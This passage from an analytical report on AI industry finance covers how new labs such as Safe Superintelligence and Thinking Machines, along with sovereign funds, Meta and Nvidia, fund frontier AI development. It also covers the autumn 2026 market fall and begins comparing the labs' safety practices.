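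The merger removed an independent company but left the number of frontier developers unchanged, so it did not make an agreement among them simpler. It may have changed xAI's incentive to race. In Polborn's model, a player that already has a valuable business has less to gain from taking risks, and SpaceX now has both Starlink and rent from Anthropic to protect. But the rental deal also gives Anthropic more chips to race with.

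## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and other labs funded before a product

xAI could draw on Musk's fortune, his social network and eventually his rocket company. Most new AI laboratories have nothing of the kind. Some still raise a billion dollars or more on the reputation of a few researchers, before they have revenue or anything to sell. The two best known of these pre-product entrants, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, were both started by former OpenAI executives. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing. Thinking Machines has released several models, and even the best of them is well short of the frontier.

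### What Safe Superintelligence has raised

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | about $5bn (reported) | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global |
| Spring 2025 | $2bn | about $32bn (reported) | Greenoaks |
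| July 2026 | $5bn (reported) | not disclosed | Nvidia |

Published totals for Safe Superintelligence conflict. The firmest figure is the $3 billion that Sutskever said in November 2025 it had raised, which matches the first two rounds. NVIDIA confirmed in July 2026 that it had invested but gave no amount. The $5 billion figure comes from a person briefed on the deal, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). Bloomberg had already reported the size of the investment. Safe Superintelligence has therefore raised at least $3 billion and probably about $8 billion.

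The valuation at which Nvidia invested is also unknown. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) values Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion, but that appears to be the 2025 figure. If Nvidia did invest $5 billion at that valuation, it now owns about 14% of the company.

Safe Superintelligence had mainly used Google's TPU chips, 余 reports. The new deal gives it Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and the company expects to have ten times as much compute within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Outsiders don't know how much compute it had before, so they can only guess what the increase will cost. Suppose it had been spending $200 million a year. Ten times as much compute would cost $2 billion a year at the same prices, or 4% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, and Nvidia's $5 billion would last two and a half years.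 If it had been spending $500 million a year, the money would last one year, and its annual spending would be a tenth of OpenAI's. Newer chips do more per dollar, so the actual cost should be somewhat lower.

The gap for any single experiment is narrower, as Sutskever has argued, but Safe Superintelligence can't afford many failed experiments at full scale.

Safe Superintelligence had about 50 employees in mid-2025 and had raised about $60 million for each of them. By then Gross was leaving for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company first. Sutskever and Levy now run Safe Superintelligence.

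Outsiders have very little evidence for judging Safe Superintelligence's research. 余 describes Sutskever's view that today's language models generalise poorly, doing very well at particular tasks but failing when the setting changes. He wants a way of learning closer to the brain's. Nvidia invested after what its announcement called "rare access" to the research, and its engineers are well qualified to assess it. But Nvidia was also winning a customer from Google, so it may have accepted weaker evidence than an investor with no chips to sell would have. Two people briefed on the deal told Seetharaman that it came together within weeks, which would have left little time to test claims about a new method.

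### Thinking Machines' money and departures

Mira Murati started Thinking Machines in February 2025 with five co-founders, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* describes a starting team of 30, including recruits from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. By July, Andreessen Horowitz had led a $2 billion investment. Some reports value the company at $10 billion in that round, which excludes the new money, and others at $12 billion, which includes it.

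That October, Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, a service that lets developers customise open models. The company soon sought up to $5 billion more in funding, and one source put its target valuation at $50 billion or above, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*.

Thinking Machines was still in funding talks in January 2026 when several employees left. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that five employees left in one week, four of them for OpenAI, and that investors grew uneasy. Another co-founder had gone to Meta the previous autumn, so the company had lost three of its six founders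 in less than a year. The round at a $50 billion valuation never happened, and Park (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation*, calls it a failure and treats the price discussed later as a markdown.

People kept leaving Thinking Machines. By May, 13 of the 42 people that Business Insider (2026) counted as the founding team had left, some for very large pay offers from Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Early employees were also receiving their first shares around then, so they gave up less money by leaving. The company hired well-regarded replacements, though.

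In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had bought a stake of undisclosed size and that the two companies would deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, nineteen times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round. The company will presumably have to rent the machines and find the money over time.

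In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking a new round of $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The Information then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half to come from Nvidia. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that most other outlets had already repeated the smaller figure. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks.

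Thinking Machines was still preparing a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation on 6 November, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). No report that the round had closed had appeared by early December, so $40 billion is still an asking price. The only money the company has certainly raised is $2 billion plus whatever Nvidia put in. On the earlier arithmetic, investors would break even at $40 billion only if the company had about a 9% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion under the generous assumptions, or 38% under the harsh ones.

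### What Thinking Machines has built

Thinking Machines Lab trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch on 45 trillion pieces of text, images, audio and video. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and each piece of data:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is slightly more than DeepSeek V4 would need by the same rule. At the chip speeds and prices in Denain and Wu's method, the run would have cost about $24 million, with a plausible range of $13 million to $62 million. Even the top of that range is about 3% of the $2 billion round. Experiments, staff and later stages of training cost more, but a new laboratory with $2 billion can afford to train its own large model.

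Thinking Machines' model Inkling did quite well when it came out in July 2026. It scored 1257 on Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model made them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1260 and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333. If those scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer the leader's application to Inkling's about 61% of the time. However, building web pages is one of the easier tasks on which to keep up with the leading models, and Thinking Machines chose which results to publish. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model as built for firms to fine-tune, or train further on their own examples.

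Thinking Machines' models did less well on broader tests. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, has scored three of the lab's later models on an index that combines many tests. The comparison models in the table are from the same reports.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 276bn (12bn) | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594bn (17bn) | 31 |
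| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 26bn (5.4bn) | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | | | 31 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (max) | | | 28 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B | | | 20 |

The full-sized Inkling would probably also score around 13, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the two models perform about equally well. Grok 4.6's August score of 61 may come from an earlier version of the index, so it can't safely be compared with these scores.

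The rise from 13 to 31 in just over three months is large. On a test of automating office work, the score rose from 5% to 46%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Part of the gain came from letting the model work longer. It writes about four times as much text per task as Inkling-Small and costs nearly six times as much to use. The company planned to publish the model's weights the following week, after outside safety tests. Its score would then make it the best open-weight model from outside China.

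Chinese developers are still ahead of Thinking Machines Lab. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports scores on six coding and research tests. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, also a small model, beat Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests for which both have scores. Inkling 2 Small and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each won three of the six. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models in July, so on these tests Thinking Machines was about four months behind Moonshot and further behind the leaders. On a separate set of 69 problems in speeding up code for AI chips, Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average, Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.

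Thinking Machines has also done original engineering. Its Inkling 2 Mini model sends each piece of text through half of its layers three times, so a small model can do more work on a hard problem. It matches Qwen3.8 27B with about 2.8 times less computation, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), and it can run on a laptop. But it costs $0.59 per task on the company's own service, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores higher for $0.15. Inkling therefore makes more sense for customers who want to retrain a model or keep data on their own machines than for those who only want cheap answers.

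Twenty-one months after its founding, Thinking Machines was behind the leading labs but respectable. xAI had gone further in seventeen months, though it spent about $7 billion and the frontier was cheaper to reach then. Thinking Machines still released models after losing a third of its founding team, but it is unknown how much better they would have been if those people had stayed.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

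Three earlier entrants had left the race by the end of 2024, all within three years of their founding.

Inflection AI is the closest precedent. Reid Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded it in 2022, and it raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 it released a model that it described as close to GPT-4 and trained with 40% of the compute. Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft less than two weeks later. So Inflection had more or less kept up technically, but it lacked a business. Its chatbot, Pi, earned very little, and the next model would have cost far more. The remaining company turned to selling AI to other businesses.

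Adept raised about $415 million to build AI that could operate ordinary office software. Amazon hired most of its founders in June 2024.

Character.AI, whose popular chatbots play fictional characters, had raised a little under $200 million when Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license its technology and rehire its two founders. The company kept its users but stopped training its own large models. Early investors made large returns even though the company never reached the frontier, which helps explain why investors keep funding similar labs.

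Safe Superintelligence was two and a half years old in December 2026, about the age at which these three gave up. Unlike Inflection, it has no users to serve, which saves money, and it has backers who agreed from the start to wait. Those backers still have to decide, with no revenue to go by, whether to pay for the next increase in compute.

### A billion dollars is about a week of compute

Former employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and other large laboratories have founded many more companies on the same pattern. Here are seven of the best known, including the two already described. Funding figures for the other five cover rounds up to the date shown, and some of these companies may have raised more since.

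| Laboratory | Known funding | Aim | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $3bn, plus a reported $5bn | Superintelligence as its only product | New and secret |
| Thinking Machines | $2bn, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Models that customers can adapt | Similar to the leaders' |
| Reflection AI | $2bn (October 2025) | Open-weight frontier models | Similar to the leaders' |
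| Physical Intelligence | about $1.1bn (late 2025) | One general model for many kinds of robot | Different product |
| AMI Labs | $1.03bn (2026) | AI that predicts how the physical world behaves | Different method |
| Ineffable Intelligence | about $1bn (spring 2026) | AI that learns from its own experience, with little human data | Different method |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180m (January 2026) | AI that learns from far less data | Different method |

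OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The median figure in the table, $1.1 billion, would cover eight days of that spending. All seven laboratories together had raised about $15 billion, less than a third of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. If Thinking Machines closes its round, the total would rise to about $20 billion, or 40% of that budget.

A billion dollars would have paid for two and a half years of Anthropic's compute at its 2023 rate of spending, but only about nine days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. An investor who hopes to repeat Anthropic's beginnings with $1 billion is therefore making a very different bet from its early backers, even though a new laboratory doesn't need compute to serve customers.

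These labs also have few staff. Thinking Machines has about 100 people, while OpenAI has about 4,500. Small teams are better suited to researching a new idea than to running thousands of chips, collecting training problems and fixing a product that millions of people use.

### How many are racing

Only two of the seven, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, are plainly trying to build the same kind of model as the leaders. Thinking Machines is still some way behind. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis said that Inkling 2 Small would take first place among open-weight models from outside China with a score of 31, so any open-weight model Reflection has released is probably weaker than that. Both companies sell openness and control rather than the best available answers, and a lab can do that for years without catching the leaders. Thinking Machines seems to want to do more, since it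 announced with Nvidia that its gigawatt of new chips is partly for training frontier models.

Physical Intelligence competes with other robotics companies. A better robot model would take few customers from OpenAI or Anthropic and would give them little reason to hurry.

The other four are harder to classify, because they are pursuing very capable general AI by methods the leaders don't rely on. They duplicate less research than another developer of ordinary language models would. Someone worried about a race might also prefer them, because rivals don't have to rush to match a laboratory that publishes no model. AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes seem to be mainly research bets for now. Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence are more ambitious. If either found a method that worked much better than today's, it could go from having no model to having the strongest one without anyone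 outside expecting it.

That is unlikely for any one lab, since even a promising method would probably cost many billions of dollars to scale up. Investors might pay, as Nvidia did for Safe Superintelligence, or the lab could sell itself to a company that already has the chips.

Keeping a discovery secret for that long would be difficult if staff left as quickly as they did at Thinking Machines. Even employees who take no documents to their next job know which experiments worked. A leading laboratory with a hundred times the compute could test the same idea at full scale within months, so a small laboratory's breakthrough might strengthen an existing competitor instead of adding a new one.

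## Sovereign funds, large technology companies and chip makers as funders

Most investors back an AI laboratory to make money, and they stop when they expect to lose it. If every funder did this, a few years of poor returns would probably reduce the number of frontier developers. Poor returns are quite possible. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

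Some of the largest funders gain something from a laboratory besides the value of its shares. Suppose a stake that costs $1 billion is worth only $700 million on average, after allowing for risk. A pension fund should refuse it. A chip maker that expects $400 million of extra profit from the laboratory's orders should accept, and so should a government that would pay $400 million to have a supplier of its own. Funders like these can keep a laboratory running after ordinary investors have stopped funding it.

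### Gulf sovereign funds

A sovereign fund is a state-owned investment fund. The Gulf states built theirs on oil and gas income. AI appeals to them because it could earn money when oil no longer does, and because a government that helps fund a leading developer can expect some influence over where the developer builds and whom it serves.

Abu Dhabi's MGX, which the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded, has invested in three competing developers.

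| Month in 2026 | Company | Size of round | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20bn | Investor |
| February | Anthropic | $30bn | Co-leader |
| March | OpenAI | $122bn | Co-leader |
| May | Anthropic | $65bn | Investor |
| November | Anthropic's stock-market listing | | Investor |

The private rounds reported in Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, total $237 billion. MGX's first fund, which closed in summer 2026 with $49 billion, could have paid for only about a fifth of that. OpenAI and Anthropic raised 52% of the $416.6 billion that went to AI companies in the first half of 2026.

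MGX also has less freedom to ignore returns than a fund that spends only its government's money, because it has outside investors. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outside investors for such a fund. 卜 writes in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* that these investors include other states' funds and pension funds, and pension funds gain little from Abu Dhabi's influence. 卜 adds that MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone.

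So far MGX has not had to choose between influence and profit. Its Anthropic shares showed a paper gain of about $20 billion on 19 November, Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Meanwhile, OpenAI has become a supplier to Abu Dhabi, where it signed four agreements in November covering work from government permits to Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

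Saudi Arabia tied its investment more directly to building data centres at home. Its Public Investment Fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. In November 2025, xAI agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom with Humain, which then invested $3 billion in xAI's January 2026 funding round. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the same round and had also invested in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025.

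### Meta's advertising profits

Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, can pay for AI with income from their other businesses. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from advertising, and spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other equipment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That spending equals 70% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in the whole year, although Meta also uses its equipment to choose posts and advertisements for 3.6 billion daily users.

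杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* that Meta's operations produced $32.8 billion of cash in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and $96.9 billion over the first nine months. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on equipment in 2026, so it can cover most of that from its own cash flow. An independent laboratory with the same plans would have had to raise more than OpenAI did in its record round.

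Meta's money bought chips much sooner than it bought a competitive model. Epoch AI already counted Meta among the five developers with frontier-scale compute in late 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Muse Wonder as "our first frontier model" only in October 2026 (Meta, 2026). In November, Artificial Analysis scored it at 44, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

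One reason for Meta to keep spending on AI is the fear that people will ask a rival's AI assistant for things they now find through Meta's apps. Without a $9.9 billion legal charge, those apps would have earned about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion a year. Suppose there is a 20% chance that rival assistants will permanently take half of that profit, and that a good model of its own would cut the chance to 10%. At 20 times annual profit, that half is worth about $1.1 trillion, so reducing the risk by 10 percentage points is worth about $108 billion, which is less than Meta's capital spending for 2026.

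On these assumptions, fear of displacement would justify one very expensive year, but not several. Meta also needs the spending to increase its income. Better advertising systems may already be increasing it, since the average price of an advertisement rose 14% in a year. The new models have not yet been shown to do the same. Zuckerberg told investors that Muse would use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year and could become highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

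Other hyperscalers fund independent developers as well as their own models. In February 2026 Amazon pledged $50 billion to OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional. Melissa Otto of S&P Global forecasts that the sector will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

### Why Nvidia pays its customers

Nvidia gains when many developers buy its chips. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

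Such an investment can cost Nvidia less than it appears to. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on Nvidia systems that cost $300 million to make. Nvidia gets its $1 billion back, so its shares in the laboratory have effectively cost it $300 million, and it profits if they end up worth more than that. But if another customer would have bought the same systems, the investment adds nothing to sales, and Nvidia, like any other investor, needs the shares to be worth the full $1 billion to break even.

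People call such arrangements circular because the investor's money returns to it as revenue. Nvidia's deal with Thinking Machines would work like this:

1. Nvidia buys shares in Thinking Machines, as it did in March 2026. Nvidia records an investment, and the laboratory receives cash.
2. The laboratory, or more likely a cloud company that rents to it, orders the gigawatt of Nvidia systems that Thinking Machines has agreed to deploy. A cloud company can borrow most of the price, using the laboratory's rental contract to show lenders how it will repay them.
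3. Nvidia delivers the systems and reports their price as revenue.
4. If the laboratory later sells shares at a higher price, Nvidia can also record a gain on its stake.

Only the investment and the agreement had happened by December. Much of the deal depends on lenders. Even with the $2.5 billion to $3 billion that it may add in the laboratory's next round, according to Dina, Nvidia's money would pay for a small part of the equipment and make the rest easier to finance.

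There is little sign that circular deals accounted for most of Nvidia's sales in 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It spent an average of $19.4 billion a quarter on shares in other companies. If all of that money had come back as chip orders, it would have made up about a sixth of Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter. The proportion could be higher if those companies also borrowed to buy chips, but compute was scarce enough that Nvidia could probably have sold many of the same chips to other buyers.

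### If demand falls

Circular deals become more dangerous when chips are plentiful. If a laboratory's customers spend less, it may rent less capacity or fail to pay for what it has ordered. Its cloud supplier then struggles to repay its loans, and lenders become less willing to finance the next data centre. Nvidia loses sales while its stake in the laboratory loses value. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, called Nvidia "double exposed".

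Nvidia's guarantees add to that exposure. It has promised to support $118 billion of other companies' debts and obligations, slightly more than its latest quarterly revenue. About $105 billion of that is for a single data-centre project in Ohio. It has also agreed that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, according to Schmedders.

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a specialised company that buys AI chips and rents them out. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of its revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the company has to find new customers before it has repaid the loan. Nvidia's promise reassures lenders, but Nvidia would have to keep it just when its own sales were falling.

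Demand may already be growing more slowly. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp that showed businesses' spending on AI levelling out in October. A slowdown would take time to appear in Nvidia's revenue because its customers order chips well in advance.

### National champions in France and China

Governments support national champions so that their countries don't depend on foreign suppliers. France's main candidate is Mistral AI. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, supplied €1.3 billion of Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, also invested.

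Varghese reports that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan a data-centre campus of up to three gigawatts in France, and that Mistral will have priority access to its computing power. Three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Mistral could not finance that alone, and the project needs money from Abu Dhabi even with the French state involved. Priority access would give Mistral first claim on a large campus, which most small developers lack, and other customers could pay for the capacity it did not need.

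In March 2025, state-backed investors from the Chinese cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Z.ai, then called Zhipu. That sum would last OpenAI less than two days in 2026, but it was significant for a fast follower like Z.ai. It was slightly more than the company spent on research compute in the year to mid-2025.

Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early work from the fund's profits, without venture capital. In its early years, DeepSeek therefore depended on its owner's money, as Blue Origin did, more than on state backing. It could have lost that funding if High-Flyer had lost money trading or Liang had changed his mind.

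### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock-market value between June and mid-November, according to Schmedders, although their shares recovered somewhat at the end of November. Nvidia, which had been worth $5 trillion in 2025, was worth $3.7 trillion on 18 November.

Lenders became cautious before the worst of the fall. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described weak demand for AI companies' bonds in September, while banks and industrial companies still borrowed easily. By October CoreWeave's borrowing costs had surged (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*), and insurance against defaults by US technology companies cost more than ever, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*.

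The damage was very uneven. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays above a safe benchmark. Reuters compared how spreads changed over the three months to early December, and the table applies the increases to a new $10 billion loan.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra interest per year on $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | $15m |
| Chip makers | 0.30 points | $30m |
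| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | $118m |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $178m |
| CoreWeave and similar companies | 5.57 points | $557m |

The last row comes from 中财网's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026) and the others from The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). Both articles summarise the Reuters analysis. Neoclouds' bonds yielded about 17.5% after the fall. CoreWeave said it would avoid expensive unsecured loans and borrow more cheaply against its Nvidia chips.

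The fall also stopped some fundraising by companies that build data centres and power projects. AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy paused or withdrew planned stock-market listings in October, according to Mark (2026), in *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*. Banks tightened their terms even for some borrowers with guarantees from hyperscalers, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026).

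Leading model developers could still raise money. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. MGX bought more Anthropic shares and, in the same week, joined a $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Thinking Machines' unfinished round is weak evidence of a change, because the lab began raising money before the worst of the fall.

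The fall had not visibly reduced the largest spending plans either. On 21 October, when AI bonds were already losing value, Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. But by October, a company can't easily cancel most of that year's construction. Plans for 2027 will be a better test, but the $1.2 trillion spending forecast was made before the worst November losses.

### Shareholders, oil, chips and power

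Shareholders have little direct control over Meta, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. The company plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it pay for acquisitions, investments and staff without reducing his control. Shareholders have more say at Nvidia, which spent $61.2 billion buying back its own shares in the same nine months, slightly more than it invested in other companies. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, has called returns to shareholders a "super top priority". If Nvidia's income fell, laboratories would have to compete with shareholders for less cash.

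Lenders can restrain even a company whose controlling shareholder can't be outvoted. Meta owns a fifth of the venture building its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The project borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90% of its value. It should have $1.12 available for each dollar of debt payments due, so it could no longer cover them if its income fell by more than about 11%. Meta can leave the leases every four years but must compensate the lenders if the buildings then sell for less than an agreed price. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it also changed its outlook to negative on the debt of Hyperion and a second Meta project in Texas. Schmedders warns that separate investments could lose value together if one large customer merely reduced its plans.

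Sovereign funds depend on energy income and on peace in the Gulf. One Abu Dhabi fund sold billions of dollars of US shares in May 2026, according to a headline from Wallstreetcn, the site that published 卜's report. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that market professionals surveyed that spring named an escalation of the conflict with Iran and worries about AI valuations as possible causes of a market fall. An escalation could therefore reduce Gulf funds' income and AI companies' value at the same time, leaving the funds short of money when laboratories most needed it.

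Export controls also limit what money can buy. The United States controls sales of advanced chips to the Gulf, and in November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. That many chips would need roughly 70 to 80 megawatts, far less than the 500 megawatts planned for Humain's site. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. State support can't fully solve that problem until Chinese companies make comparable chips in large numbers.

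Electricity limits newcomers more than established companies. A hyperscaler that secured power years ago can fill its buildings with new chips, while a laboratory with $5 billion and no site has to rent capacity. Abu Dhabi has cheap energy, which makes its backing more useful than the same amount from elsewhere. In the United States, opposition to data centres in the November midterm elections could make new sites harder to obtain.

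### Who adds a new frontier developer

The Gulf funds have mainly helped existing developers grow. xAI is a partial exception, but it had already reached the frontier when Humain, MGX and Qatar's fund joined its $20 billion round. Their money helped keep it going until it merged with SpaceX a few weeks later. MGX will probably continue to prefer companies with large revenues because it has outside investors to satisfy.

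Hyperscalers keep the number of frontier competitors from falling very far. Three of the five frontier developers Epoch AI counts, Google, Meta and to a lesser extent SpaceX, can use profits from other businesses to stay at the frontier while their AI products lose money. Hyperscalers' profits also support independent developers, though Amazon's pledge to OpenAI strengthened a company that was already a leader. A long period of poor returns on AI would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, even though their models may be better, because they earn almost all their income from AI.

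Government support mostly increases the number of companies that trail the frontier. It may help Mistral and Z.ai last longer, but neither has had enough money or chips to match the leaders' research. If their governments decided that being six months behind was unacceptable, they would have to increase their funding many times over.

Nvidia is the funder most likely to add a new frontier developer, because it gains from another laboratory buying its chips, even if that laboratory never leads. Its reported $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence would be well over half of everything that company has raised. Yet Nvidia pledged $30 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, and its smaller investments are the easiest to cut. In a slump, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines would need Nvidia's money most when Nvidia's revenue was falling, and unlike OpenAI they would have few sales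 to cover their expenses.

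## Whether newcomers weaken safety norms

Much of the pressure on AI developers to test models carefully before release comes from safety norms, the practices people expect them to follow even when nobody forces them to. Four are common enough to compare: publishing a safety framework that sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, publishing test results when a model is released, letting outsiders test the model before release, and reporting serious incidents.

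A newcomer might weaken these norms by ignoring them. It might also give older companies a reason to relax their own rules, as most of the racing models predict. Where governments have turned a norm into law, the law may not cover a laboratory with no sales.

### How older and newer companies compare

The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The risk assessment grade covers a company's own tests and outside testing, and the information sharing grade includes incident reporting.

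| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D− |
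| Mistral | not rated | F | F | F | D− |

The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the three youngest, all founded in 2023. They average 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the other six average 1.67. Location explains part of the gap, because every company outside the United States did badly. But DeepSeek and Mistral scored below the older Z.ai and Alibaba, and xAI scored below every other American company.

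Nine companies are too few to show whether newcomers weaken safety norms. Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the best grade but is younger than the other five companies that passed. Age and money don't guarantee good practice either. In December the Future of Life Institute (2025) counted Meta, an older and wealthy company, among those lagging behind.

The index is an imperfect measure of safety. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a secretive company can look careless. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer. The institute also added indicators for major incidents and military use, which may partly explain xAI's fall from D to F. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, had been a paid expert for Musk's side in the OpenAI trial, though any bias from that should have helped xAI.

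METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes xAI and much smaller companies such as Magic and Cohere, so a new or small developer can publish a framework if it wants to. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list.

Outside testing is weak even at the leading companies. The index's reviewers found almost no truly independent review of any company's safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A newcomer that skips outside testing ignores a norm that the leaders only partly follow.

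Incident reporting is the hardest practice to compare, because nobody outside a company knows which incidents it left out. OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of malicious uses it has stopped. In its current framework, xAI promises to report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it.

### xAI's late and missing reports

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025. It covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised an updated version within three months. The update took six.

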